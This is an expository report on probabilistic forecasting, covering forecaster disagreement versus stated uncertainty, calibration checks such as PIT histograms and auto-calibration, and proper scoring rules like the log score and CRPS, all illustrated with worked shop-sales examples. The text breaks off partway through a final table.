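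Disagreement can fall while uncertainty rises. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a "stale-consensus effect", in which forecasters with old information all predict values close to the long-run average. Suppose a shop's weekly sales have a long-run mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and on average 80% of any deviation from the mean carries over to the next week. If one forecaster's latest figures are from one week before the target week and another's are from two weeks before, the centres of their forecasts typically differ by 9.6 units, and the forecasts have standard deviations of 12.0 and 15.4. If the figures are from ten and eleven weeks before, the typical difference shrinks to 1.3 units, but both standard deviations rise to 19.9.

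### Disagreement and forecast errors

McNees examined whether the consensus forecast in the Blue Chip survey of American forecasters was less accurate when the forecasters disagreed more. For the October forecasts of real gross national product covering 1978 to 1992, the correlation between the range of the forecasts and the size of the consensus forecast's error was −0.19. Among five other variables, including unemployment and housing starts, the highest correlation was 0.19.

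These tests are weak. With 15 years of data, a correlation has to be above about 0.5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so McNees could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The survey's membership also changed from year to year, which can alter the range even if nobody changes their mind. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) warns of the same problem in the European Central Bank's survey, where forecasters skip rounds and return after long gaps.

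McNees therefore repeated the comparison for 12 forecasters who had predicted all six variables every year, this time using the standard deviation of their forecasts and the average size of their individual errors. The highest correlation was 0.33. For real output it was 0.31, or 0.17 with 1982 excluded.

Part of any such correlation is arithmetic. As Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, set out, the following holds for any outcome:

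Average squared individual error = squared error of the average forecast + disagreement²

Individual errors therefore tend to be larger when forecasters disagree more, even if the consensus is no less accurate.

McNees also examined 33 regular participants in the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks for probabilities, from 1969 to 1993. The standard deviations of their own inflation forecasts were mostly unrelated to the size of their errors too, so a weak link with errors doesn't show that disagreement is a worse measure than stated spread.

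### Disagreement and stated uncertainty

Rich and Tracy compared disagreement with the uncertainty forecasters reported. They used one-year-ahead forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey for 1999 to 2014, which had about 50 respondents in an average quarter. They measured each forecaster's uncertainty by the interquartile range of their distribution, and each forecaster's disagreement by the average distance between their point forecast and everyone else's.

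Differences in disagreement accounted for 1.7% of the variation in uncertainty about economic growth, 0.4% for inflation and 0.5% for unemployment. When Rich and Tracy measured the distance between whole distributions instead of point forecasts, the figures rose to between 8% and 12%. But this distance depends partly on how wide the distributions are. By the same method, A's and B's distributions are 12 units apart, although they have the same centre.

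Uncertainty and disagreement varied for different reasons. Lasting differences between respondents accounted for 41% to 46% of the variation in uncertainty, and the date of the survey for only 8% to 11%. For disagreement between point forecasts, the date accounted for 28% to 41% of the variation, and lasting differences between respondents for 7% to 10%.

Economists who use disagreement as a substitute usually want to follow uncertainty over time, not to compare individuals. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, provides evidence on this from the same survey, using rounds from 1999 to 2026. Vansteenberghe fitted lines relating the average individual variance and the variance of the centres to the consensus forecast of inflation a year ahead. Taking square roots of the fitted values gives these figures, in percentage points:

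| Consensus inflation forecast | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical individual standard deviation | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| Disagreement | 0.39 | 0.19 | 1.03 |

At the bank's 2% target, disagreement is less than a third of the typical forecaster's stated standard deviation. At 3%, disagreement is more than five times its level at the target, while individual standard deviations are not quite double. At 1%, disagreement is twice its level at the target, but individual standard deviations are the same. No fixed multiplier could therefore convert disagreement into uncertainty across these cases. The figures for high inflation are less certain because many forecasters in 2022 and 2023 put a lot of probability in the survey's open top bin.

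### Disagreement over whole distributions

*Understanding the Sources of Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Rossi, Sekhposyan and Soupre, 2020) separates disagreement from the rest of forecast error in the American survey's growth forecasts for 1981 to 2014. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% probability that growth will be below 2%, another gives 60%, and growth does fall below 2%. Their squared errors are 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.4² = 0.16, which average 0.40. The pooled forecast, which averages the two probabilities, is 40% and has a squared error of 0.36. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two probabilities, which measures their disagreement.

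Rossi and colleagues added up these three quantities over all possible growth thresholds, not just 2%. Measured this way, the average individual error equals the pool's error plus disagreement. They call this average "uncertainty", although it depends on the outcome as well as the forecasts.

Disagreement was a small part of total uncertainty. It fell gradually until the 2007 financial crisis, while total uncertainty rose sharply in the early 1980s, in the early 2000s and during the crisis. Disagreement peaked only in 2009, after the recession had ended, so a reader relying on it would have noticed the crisis late.

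Two details weaken the case against disagreement specifically. Rossi and colleagues say disagreement was small because they measured differences in forecasters' probabilities instead of differences in the centres of their forecasts. They also found that the spread of the pooled forecast, which is calculated without outcomes, stayed fairly constant until 2007 and rose only towards the end of the recession, so stated uncertainty was a late signal too.

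### More disagreement, similar accuracy

Disagreement also depends on whom the survey asks. *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (Meyer, Mihaylov, Navarrete and Weitz, Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta working paper, October 2026) compares growth forecasts by company finance chiefs with those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The finance chiefs disagreed with one another about three times as much as the professionals did and had larger individual errors, but the two groups' consensus forecasts were about equally accurate.

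This can happen if each forecaster's error has a part that everyone shares and a private part that averages out. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2025) studies a model like this, with equally correlated errors. Suppose the shared part has a standard deviation of 4 in both groups, while the private part has a standard deviation of 3 for professionals and 9 for finance chiefs. The typical individual error is then 5 for professionals and 9.8 for finance chiefs. With 40 professionals, the typical error of the consensus is √(16 + 9/40) ≈ 4.03, and with 400 finance chiefs it is √(16 + 81/400) ≈ 4.03. Disagreement is three times as large among the finance chiefs because it reflects only the private errors, which hardly affect the consensus.

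Meyer and colleagues also measured how the error in the finance chiefs' consensus changed as the group grew. The error fell with an elasticity of −0.17, so doubling the size of the group reduced it by about 11%. If the errors had been independent, doubling would have reduced it by 29%. They conclude that shared errors limit the accuracy of the consensus, however many people answer.

### When disagreement is informative

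High disagreement guarantees that some forecasters will be wrong. In the group that is split between 80.6 and 119.4, at least five of the ten will miss by 19.4 units or more, whatever sales turn out to be. That is 3.9 of their own standard deviations, and a calibrated forecaster with a normal distribution misses by that much roughly once in 9,000 forecasts. So we know before the week begins that some of these standard deviations are almost certainly too small. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee that the forecasters are right, because they can all make the same mistake.

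Changes in disagreement can also be informative if the same people keep answering the same question. Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009), in *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, found that disagreement about output, unemployment and similar variables rose by about 40% in recessions. Evidence that disagreement follows forecasters' stated uncertainty is mixed. Rich and Tracy cite Lahiri and Sheng, who found a meaningful link in the American survey only when volatility was low, and Boero, Smith and Wallis, who found a strong correlation in the Bank of England's survey once they included the financial crisis.

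A forecaster's distance from the others weakly predicts the size of that forecaster's error. Rich and Tracy found that people whose forecasts were further from the rest made larger errors, after allowing for the date and for lasting differences between people. Forecasters' stated uncertainty had almost no such relationship with the errors of their point forecasts. However, most of the variation in those errors depended on the date, and disagreement accounted for less than 3% of it.

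A survey can still be useful when its forecasters disagree widely. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Accuracy and Forecaster Disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024) compared the survey with a benchmark statistical model and found that, in many cases, the survey's accuracy relative to the model improved as disagreement rose.

### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts can be too wide

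Replacing disagreement with the pool's full variance includes the individual uncertainty that disagreement omits, but the resulting standard deviation is too large if each forecaster's is already correct.

If every forecaster's variance matches their average squared error, then by the earlier identity the average squared error of the consensus is the average individual variance minus the average squared disagreement. The pool's variance is the average individual variance plus that same amount, so Knüppel and Krüger conclude that it is too large by twice the expected squared disagreement.

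An adaptation of their example shows why. A shop's sales are 100 plus the effects of weather and local events and chance variation. These three terms are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 16, 16 and 12 respectively. One forecaster knows only the weather effect and the other only the events effect, so each correctly states a standard deviation of √(16² + 12²) = 20.

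The average of their centres includes half of each effect, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of √(8² + 8² + 12²) ≈ 16.5. The expected squared disagreement is 128, so the pool's average variance is 400 + 128 = 528, a standard deviation of about 23. The pool's 90% intervals would contain about 97% of outcomes. A forecaster who knew both effects could state a standard deviation of 12.

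In this example, disagreement also doesn't help predict the size of the consensus forecast's error. The gap between the centres depends on the difference between the two effects, while the error depends on their sum, and here the difference gives no information about the sum. McNees's weak correlations could therefore occur even if every forecaster described their own uncertainty correctly.

Knüppel and Krüger propose moving all the distributions to a common centre before averaging them, which removes disagreement from the variance. The result is still too wide, but less so. In the example, its standard deviation is 20 when it should be 16.5. They tested the method on two models' forecasts of American inflation from 1976 to 2018. It made no significant difference one quarter ahead, but generally scored slightly better than the ordinary pool at two to five quarters.

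The correction can make the pooled forecast worse if the individual distributions are too narrow, because disagreement between forecasters then adds width that the pooled distribution would otherwise lack. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether the individual forecasters are overconfident.

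## Calibration and sharpness

Whether an individual forecaster is overconfident depends on how the stated distribution compares with the one that produces the outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) sets out a simple framework for that comparison. On each occasion, the outcome is drawn at random from a true distribution. The forecaster, who has at most the information that determines the true distribution, states a predictive distribution. An ideal forecaster states the true distribution every time.

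Nobody can observe the true distribution of outcomes, so Gneiting and colleagues propose an aim that people can check against the outcomes themselves: make the predictive distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. A forecaster can always increase sharpness by halving every stated standard deviation, so greater sharpness is an improvement only if the forecasts remain calibrated.

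### The probability integral transform

A calibration check uses, for each outcome x, the probability F(x) that the forecaster gave to values no higher than x. This number is called the probability integral transform, or PIT. If the shop's sales come to 110, the PIT value is 0.98 for forecaster A and 0.69 for forecaster B, because A gave a 2% chance of sales above 110 and B gave 31%.

When the stated distributions are correct, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A value below 0.1 means the outcome fell in the lowest tenth of the forecaster's distribution, which happens 10% of the time if the forecasts are correct, and the same holds for any other probability. Gneiting and colleagues call a forecaster probabilistically calibrated if the PIT values are uniform in the long run. Such a forecaster's intervals have the right coverage, since an outcome lies inside the central 90% interval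 exactly when its PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95.

Analysts usually plot the values as a histogram and look at its shape. The figures below are for normal distributions when the true standard deviation is 10.

| Forecast | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.5 | PIT above 0.9 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation of 5 | 26% | 5% | 26% | U |
| Standard deviation of 20 | 0.5% | 19% | 0.5% | Hump |
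| Centre 5 units too low | 4% | 8% | 22% | Slope |

A U-shaped histogram often means the forecasts are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means their centres are biased. Weather forecasters use a similar chart, the rank histogram, for sets of model runs.

A U-shaped PIT histogram can come from misplaced centres rather than standard deviations that are too low. One forecaster in the 2007 paper gives the correct standard deviation of 1, but centres the forecasts one unit too high half the time and one unit too low the other half. About 20% of the PIT values then fall in each outer tenth of the range. Raising the standard deviation to 1.41 would largely flatten the histogram, but correcting the centres would flatten it completely and leave the forecasts sharper.

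### Marginal calibration

A forecaster is marginally calibrated if the average of its predictive distributions matches the overall distribution of outcomes. For a weather service, this means the climate in its forecasts matches the real climate.

Marginal calibration doesn't imply probabilistic calibration. A forecaster who gets the sign wrong predicts a busy week whenever a quiet one is coming, and vice versa. Over a year the forecasts include the right number of busy and quiet weeks, so they are marginally calibrated. But if the predictable ups and downs are as large as the chance variation around them, this forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 54% of outcomes.

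Gneiting and colleagues also define exceedance calibration, which compares the two sets of distributions at fixed thresholds, but they know of no way to check it from outcomes.

### Four forecasters with the same coverage

Gneiting and colleagues simulated four forecasters over 10,000 occasions. Each time, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. In weather forecasting, μ would stand for everything anyone could know today about tomorrow's weather.

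The ideal forecaster knows μ and states nature's distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always states the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.41.

The unfocused forecaster also knows μ, but forecasts an equal mixture of nature's distribution and a copy of it shifted by one unit, up or down at random. Hamill's forecaster, adapted from a 2001 example by the meteorologist Hamill, gives each forecast to one of three students, chosen at random. Two of them state a standard deviation of 1, but one's centre is always 0.5 too high and the other's is always 0.5 too low. The third has the right centre but states a standard deviation of 1.3.

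| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 |

All four forecasters have nearly the right coverage and PIT histograms that look flat. We can tell the ideal forecaster from the others by the widths of their prediction intervals, but not by their histograms.

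The unfocused forecaster's histogram is flat because opposite errors cancel. When the extra peak is above μ, the forecaster's median is 0.5 too high, and 69% of outcomes fall below it. When the extra peak is below μ, the median is 0.5 too low, and 31% of outcomes fall below it. The two percentages average exactly 50%, and the errors cancel in the same way at every other point of the distribution.

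Two of the four forecasters fail a check of marginal calibration. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.41, but the average of the unfocused forecaster's distributions has a standard deviation of 1.58, and the average for Hamill's forecaster has one of 1.55. The climatological forecaster passes both checks, as the ideal forecaster does.

### How better information lowers the standard deviation

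The ideal and climatological forecasters are both calibrated, although the ideal forecaster states a standard deviation of 1 and the climatological forecaster states 1.41. Half of the outcome's variance of 2 comes from μ and half from chance. The ideal forecaster knows μ, which removes the first half, so its lower standard deviation is justified. The climatological forecaster does not know μ and would be overconfident if it stated a standard deviation of 1.

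*Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) describes the aim as maximizing sharpness, subject to calibration, given the available information. A forecaster who knows less is therefore not at fault for stating a wider distribution.

Suppose the shop's sales have a long-run mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If B forecasts 100 with a standard deviation of 20 every week, B is a climatological forecaster and is calibrated. For A to be calibrated with a standard deviation of 5, A's information must explain 375 of the total variance of 400. A's central forecast would then vary from week to week with a standard deviation of √375 ≈ 19.4, and A would forecast 100 only when A expected an average week. If A instead forecasts 100 with a standard deviation of 5 every week, A's 90% intervals will contain only 32% of outcomes.

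This gives readers a simple check, because for any marginally calibrated forecaster

Variance of outcomes = average stated variance + variance of the centres

If a quantity varies a lot, a forecaster who always gives narrow distributions with nearly the same centre can't be calibrated. But satisfying the equation doesn't prove that a forecaster's information is real, because the forecaster who gets the sign wrong also satisfies it.

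Most forecasters have useful but imperfect information. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) adds a forecaster to the simulation who sees μ with random noise. If the noise has a variance of 0.5, and the forecaster treats the noisy figure as exact and states a standard deviation of 1, the 90% intervals contain 82% of outcomes, because the errors have a standard deviation of √1.5 ≈ 1.22.

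Stating a standard deviation of 1.22 would correct the coverage. But the forecaster can do better by moving each centre a third of the way towards the long-run mean of 0, since an unusually high reading is probably partly noise. The correct standard deviation is then 1.15. Both corrections produce a flat histogram, but the second produces sharper forecasts.

Gneiting and colleagues also compared three real methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind farm, on the border of Oregon and Washington. The comparison used 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003. The persistence method centres its forecast on the latest wind speed and bases the spread on recent errors. The autoregressive method fits a standard time-series model to the site's own records. The regime-switching method adds readings from two weather towers elsewhere and uses a different model for each type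 of weather.

| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 7.51 m/s |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 6.55 m/s |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 5.31 m/s |

The regime-switching method's 90% intervals are 19% narrower than the autoregressive method's. A little of that is overconfidence, since the regime-switching intervals cover only 88.4% of outcomes. If the errors were roughly normal, widening these intervals by 5% would correct this, and they would still be 15% narrower. Most of the gain must therefore come from the extra information and the better model. Checking coverage at only one level isn't enough to judge calibration. The autoregressive method's 90% intervals have almost perfect coverage, but its 50% intervals are too wide and its PIT histogram has a hump.

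### Average calibration can hide errors

Every forecast from Hamill's forecaster is either biased or too wide. Yet in the long run, the share of PIT values below any given level differs from the correct share by at most 0.0032, which is less than the typical chance variation over 10,000 outcomes.

The errors don't show in the average coverage because they offset each other. When the stated standard deviation is 1, the 90% intervals contain 86% of outcomes because the centre is off by 0.5. When the stated standard deviation is 1.3, they contain 97%. The narrower forecasts make up two-thirds of the total, so the average coverage is 89.5%, which matches the simulation.

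The forecaster's 90% intervals miss one outcome in ten overall, but the narrower ones miss one in seven and the wider ones one in thirty. The overall rate would therefore mislead anyone deciding whether to trust a low standard deviation.

### Calibration for a given spread or situation

Sorting the forecasts by their stated standard deviation reveals that Hamill's forecaster is miscalibrated. A forecaster is calibrated conditional on the stated spread if coverage is right among the narrow forecasts and among the wide ones, not just over all of them together.

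Stated standard deviations have to be compared with the spread of the errors instead of the outcomes. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) points out that even the ideal forecaster seems to fail when outcomes are used. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster always states a standard deviation of 1, but the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.41 because μ keeps changing. A better test divides each error (the outcome minus the forecast's centre) by the stated standard deviation. These standardised errors should have a standard deviation of about 1 in every group of forecasts. For Hamill's forecaster, the figure is 1.12 among the narrower forecasts and 0.77 among the wider ones.

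Sorting forecasts by their stated standard deviation can't reveal miscalibration when the forecaster always states the same one. Suppose forecaster A states a standard deviation of 5 every week, but A's errors have a standard deviation of 4 in ordinary weeks and 8 in school holidays, which make up a quarter of all weeks. A's 90% intervals cover 96% of outcomes in ordinary weeks and 70% in the holidays. Overall coverage is 89%, so A looks well calibrated unless you check the two kinds of week separately.

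Analysts could also divide the record this way by weather, season or anything else they know. Researchers now study this kind of calibration under the name multicalibration, partly because of concerns about fairness (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026, *Hierarchies of Calibration*). For example, a medical forecast might be calibrated for all patients together but not for older ones.

Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, defines a stronger standard, auto-calibration, that needs no information beyond the forecasts and outcomes. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, across all the occasions when they state a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The ideal and climatological forecasters are auto-calibrated, but the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's are not. In the holiday example, A also fails if A's distributions are normal, because errors from a mixture of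 ordinary weeks and holidays have fatter tails than a normal distribution.

Auto-calibration is easy to check for yes-or-no events, because many forecasts share the same probability. An analyst can collect all the days with a 70% forecast of rain and count how often it rained. For quantities, forecasters rarely state the same distribution twice, and Resin and colleagues describe auto-calibration as "very difficult, if not impossible, to check". They recommend combining several weaker checks, since each misses some kinds of miscalibration.

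### Whether a calibrated forecaster can be sharper than an ideal one

In their sharpness principle, Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that looking for the sharpest calibrated forecasts is equivalent to looking for ideal ones. A weaker version is that a forecaster who meets a strict enough standard of calibration can't be sharper than the ideal forecaster, and so can't be claiming more certainty on average than is justified.

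Probabilistic calibration isn't sufficient for this, as they show with a general recipe for a counterexample. For the shop, suppose sales average 100 in every week, but volatile weeks, with a standard deviation of 20, alternate with calm weeks, with a standard deviation of 5. In volatile weeks, the forecaster states an equal mixture of two normal distributions, with standard deviations of 20 and 10. In calm weeks, the forecaster halves both standard deviations, to 10 and 5.

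| | Volatile weeks | Calm weeks | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal standard deviation | 20 | 5 | 212.5 |
| Stated standard deviation | 15.8 | 7.9 | 156.25 |
| Coverage of stated 90% intervals | 81% | 99% | |

Across all weeks, coverage is exactly 90% and the PIT histogram is flat, but the forecaster is too confident in volatile weeks and too cautious in calm ones. The average stated variance is below the true average because the forecaster understates the large variances by more than it overstates the small ones. Sorting the forecasts by stated spread would again reveal these errors.

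Marginal calibration is even easier to satisfy with unjustified confidence. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2011) gives an example that Gneiting suggested. Outcomes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster divides that range into, say, ten equal slices, picks one at random each time and spreads all the probability evenly over it. The average of these forecasts matches the distribution of outcomes, so they are marginally calibrated. But each forecast has a tenth of the ideal standard deviation, and the outcome falls outside the chosen slice nine times out of ten.

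Gneiting and colleagues proved the weaker version for climatological forecasters, who state the same distribution every time. If such a forecaster is probabilistically calibrated, that distribution must be the overall distribution of outcomes. By the law of total variance, its variance is the average of nature's variances plus the variance of nature's means. It therefore can't be smaller than the ideal forecaster's average variance, and the two are equal only if nature's mean never changes.

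The shop with volatile and calm weeks is such a case, since its mean is always 100. A climatological forecaster there states a variance of 212.5 every week, which is also the ideal forecaster's average variance. Average variance therefore doesn't reflect the ideal forecaster's knowledge of which weeks will be calm, although anyone ordering stock would value that knowledge. The average standard deviation is 12.5 for the ideal forecaster and 14.6 for the climatological one.

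Machete rejects variance as a measure of sharpness and prefers entropy. In one of Machete's examples, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster alternates between putting half the probability on the bottom third of the range and putting half on the top third. The PIT histogram is flat. The forecaster is slightly less sharp than the ideal one by variance (0.0856 against 0.0833) but sharper by entropy, so whether this is a counterexample depends on the measure.

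### Later proofs and counterexamples

*On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (Pal, 2009) claims to prove that no probabilistically calibrated forecaster has a lower average variance than the ideal one. The counterexample in the 2007 paper disproves this. The proof assumes that a PIT value carries no information about which forecast it came from, but in the shop, extreme values come mostly from volatile weeks. If the assumption held, every forecast would be ideal and the result would be trivial. Pal published a correction in *Amendments and Corrections* (2010), and Machete reports a counterexample that Pal gave the same year.

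The 2007 paper left open whether a forecaster could be both probabilistically and marginally calibrated, yet sharper than the ideal forecaster. Machete offered a proof that only ideal and climatological forecasters can be calibrated in both senses, which would have ruled out such a forecaster. But an example from Gneiting and Resin contradicts it. Outcomes fall in a low, middle or high band, each one unit wide, and are spread evenly within the band. The three forecasts below occur equally often.

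| Stated probabilities (low, middle, high) | True probabilities | Stated standard deviation | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Each band gets an average probability of one third in both the forecasts and reality, so the forecaster is marginally calibrated. The PIT values are also exactly uniform. Gneiting and Resin built the example to show that a forecaster can pass both checks without being auto-calibrated. It also settles the open question, because this forecaster is slightly sharper than the ideal one, with an average stated variance of 0.708 against an average true variance of 0.743.

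Auto-calibration does rule out such cases. When an auto-calibrated forecaster states a particular distribution, the outcomes on those occasions follow that distribution. Its variance is therefore the average of nature's variances on those occasions plus the variance of nature's means, so, as with the climatological forecaster, it can't be lower than the average of nature's variances. This holds for every distribution the forecaster states, so it also holds on average across all of them. Tsyplakov proves a more general result, which covers any measure of sharpness derived from a proper scoring rule (a penalty whose expected value is lowest when forecasters report what they believe).

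The sharpness principle therefore holds for auto-calibration, which is the hardest kind to check, but not for the kinds people usually check. A forecaster with a flat PIT histogram and a low average spread may have excellent information or errors that cancel out.

### Whether sharpness needs a separate check

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, argue that the four-forecaster simulation is unrealistic for economic series, and so is weak evidence that the existing calibration checks are inadequate. In the simulation, each outcome is independent of the one before, whereas high inflation or high sales tend to persist. Their standard of complete calibration requires PIT values to be independent as well as uniform.

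A climatological forecaster can fail the extra requirement. Suppose that, on average, 80% of any deviation in the shop's sales carries over to the next week, and B forecasts 100 with a standard deviation of 20 every time. B's PIT histogram is flat in the long run. But after a week with sales of 120, the next week's sales have a 91% chance of being above 100, while B says 50%. High PIT values therefore tend to follow high ones, which shows that B is ignoring useful information and could state a lower standard deviation.

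Tsyplakov replies that independence is too narrow a standard. It suits forecasts one step ahead that use only the series' own past. Even ideal forecasts made several steps ahead can have dependent PIT values, because the periods they cover overlap. When the forecaster also has outside information, such as a weather report, independent PIT values don't prove that the forecaster has used it well. Tsyplakov (2014), in *Theoretical guidelines for a partially informed forecast examiner*, considers an examiner who has only part of the information behind a forecast, and recommends judging the forecast by auto-calibration conditional on what the examiner knows.

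Standard tests can also miss much of the available information. Tsyplakov constructs a series in which each value depends on the previous one through a formula so convoluted that ordinary tests don't detect the dependence. An analyst using those tests would accept the long-run distribution as a good forecast, although someone who knew the formula could state a far lower standard deviation and still be calibrated. Comparing the two forecasters' average scores would immediately show the difference.

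Tsyplakov, though, largely agrees with Mitchell and Wallis that sharpness does not need a separate check. Maximising sharpness subject to calibration is hard in practice, because perfect auto-calibration may be unattainable, and a proper scoring rule already accounts for both properties.

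## How scoring rules treat a narrow forecast with the wrong centre

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number based on the predictive distribution and the outcome. In this report the number is always a penalty, so lower is better, although in some papers it is a reward. Analysts average each forecaster's penalties over many forecasts and rank the forecasters by those averages.

Let S(F, y) be the penalty when a forecaster states the distribution F and the outcome is y. Suppose the forecaster believes that the outcome Y has distribution G. The rule is proper if no other forecast has a lower expected penalty than G itself:

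E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every F, when Y has distribution G

The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

Squared error is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the forecast's centre. Forecasters A and B both expect sales of 100, with standard deviations of 5 and 20, so they always get the same score. In *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, Lindgren (2026) describes an early attempt to improve on squared error by adding the forecast's variance to it. That rule isn't proper, because a forecaster can always lower the penalty by stating a smaller variance, down to a standard deviation of zero. A's penalty would be 375 lower than B's every week, whatever the shop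 sold.

### Three scores for a normal forecast

In the formulas below, the forecast is normal with centre μ and stated standard deviation s, and z = (y − μ)/s is the standardised error.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome:

Log score = ln s + ½ ln(2π) + z²/2

A narrower forecast has a smaller ln s, but its z²/2 is larger for the same miss.

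The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. For a normal forecast this gives

CRPS = s × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If sales are 112, draws from A's forecast are on average 12.0 units from the outcome and 5.6 units from each other, so A's CRPS is 12.0 − 2.8 = 9.2. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, here units sold.

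The interval score applies to a prediction interval from l to u. For a 90% interval it is

Interval score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance from the outcome to the interval, if it falls outside)

For a normal forecast, the width u − l is 3.29s. The penalty for an outcome outside the interval is multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability outside the interval, here 0.1. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds 1 to the score, but it lowers the penalty by 20 whenever the outcome is above the new end. This improves the expected score until the chance of a higher outcome falls to 1 in 20, which is where the upper end of a central 90% interval belongs. The score ignores the rest of the distribution, but *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that a weighted combination of interval scores approaches the CRPS as the number of intervals grows.

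| | A, sales of 112 | B, sales of 112 | A, sales of 103 | B, sales of 103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 5.41 | 4.09 | 2.71 | 3.93 |
| CRPS | 9.2 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 90% interval score | 92 | 66 | 16 | 66 |

A scores worse than B on all three rules if sales are 112, and better on all three if sales are 103. A has the better log score when sales are within 8.6 units of 100, the better CRPS within 8.9 units, and the better interval score within 10.7 units.

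A proper score can also reveal faults in narrow forecasts that pass a coverage check. In the four-forecaster simulation, all four had nearly the right coverage, but both the log score and the CRPS ranked the ideal forecaster first. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a series whose volatility keeps changing. The correct 95% intervals had an average width of 4.00 and an average interval score of 9.55. A rival method also covered 95% of outcomes, with an average width of 3.79, but its score was worse, at 10.64. Its intervals shrank to a single point when the series was most volatile.

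### The best spread when the centre is wrong

Suppose the outcome really has mean μ + b and standard deviation σ, so the forecast's centre is off by b. The forecast's error is then

Y − μ = (Y − μ − b) + b

The part in brackets averages zero and has variance σ², so the average squared error is σ² + b². Putting this into the log score gives

Expected log score = ln s + ½ ln(2π) + (σ² + b²)/(2s²)

Its derivative with respect to s is 1/s − (σ² + b²)/s³. This is negative when s² is below σ² + b² and positive when s² is above it, so the expected score is lowest when

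s = √(σ² + b²)

If a normal forecast's centre is off by b and the outcome's true standard deviation is σ, the expected log score is lowest when the stated standard deviation is √(σ² + b²), which is also the root mean squared error of the forecast's centre. This holds even if the outcomes aren't normal.

Suppose the shop's sales do have a standard deviation of 5, but their mean is 110, not 100. If sales are normally distributed, the expected scores are as follows.

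| Forecast | Log score | CRPS | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 100, standard deviation 5 (A) | 5.03 | 7.7 | 77 |
| Centre 100, standard deviation 11.2 | 3.83 | 6.6 | 39 |
| Centre 100, standard deviation 20 (B) | 4.07 | 7.1 | 66 |
| Centre 110, standard deviation 5 | 3.03 | 2.8 | 21 |

A states the true standard deviation of sales but still loses to B on all three scores. A loses on expected log score whenever its centre is off by more than 7 units. The second row uses a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²) ≈ 11.2. The best standard deviation for the CRPS is slightly larger, about 12.6. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) notes the same effect in epidemic forecasting, where the more uncertain of two biased forecasts can have the smaller CRPS.

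Moving the centre to 110 improves every score far more than widening does, so a forecaster who knows b should correct the centre. More often, the forecaster knows only that the centre could be wrong in either direction. If the possible error b has mean zero and standard deviation τ, the average of b² is τ², and the best spread is √(σ² + τ²), which agrees with the law of total variance. When chance contributes σ = 3 and ignorance of the centre contributes τ = 4, stating a spread of 3 instead of 5 raises A's expected log score by 0.38.

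### The cost of halving or doubling the right spread

Now suppose the centre is correct and the only error is in the spread. Let r be the stated standard deviation divided by the true one. For normal distributions, the expected penalty exceeds that of the correct forecast by

Log score: ln r + 1/(2r²) − ½

CRPS: σ × [√(2(1 + r²)) − 1 − r]/√π

| Stated standard deviation | Extra log score | Extra CRPS | Extra 90% interval score |
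|---|---|---|---|
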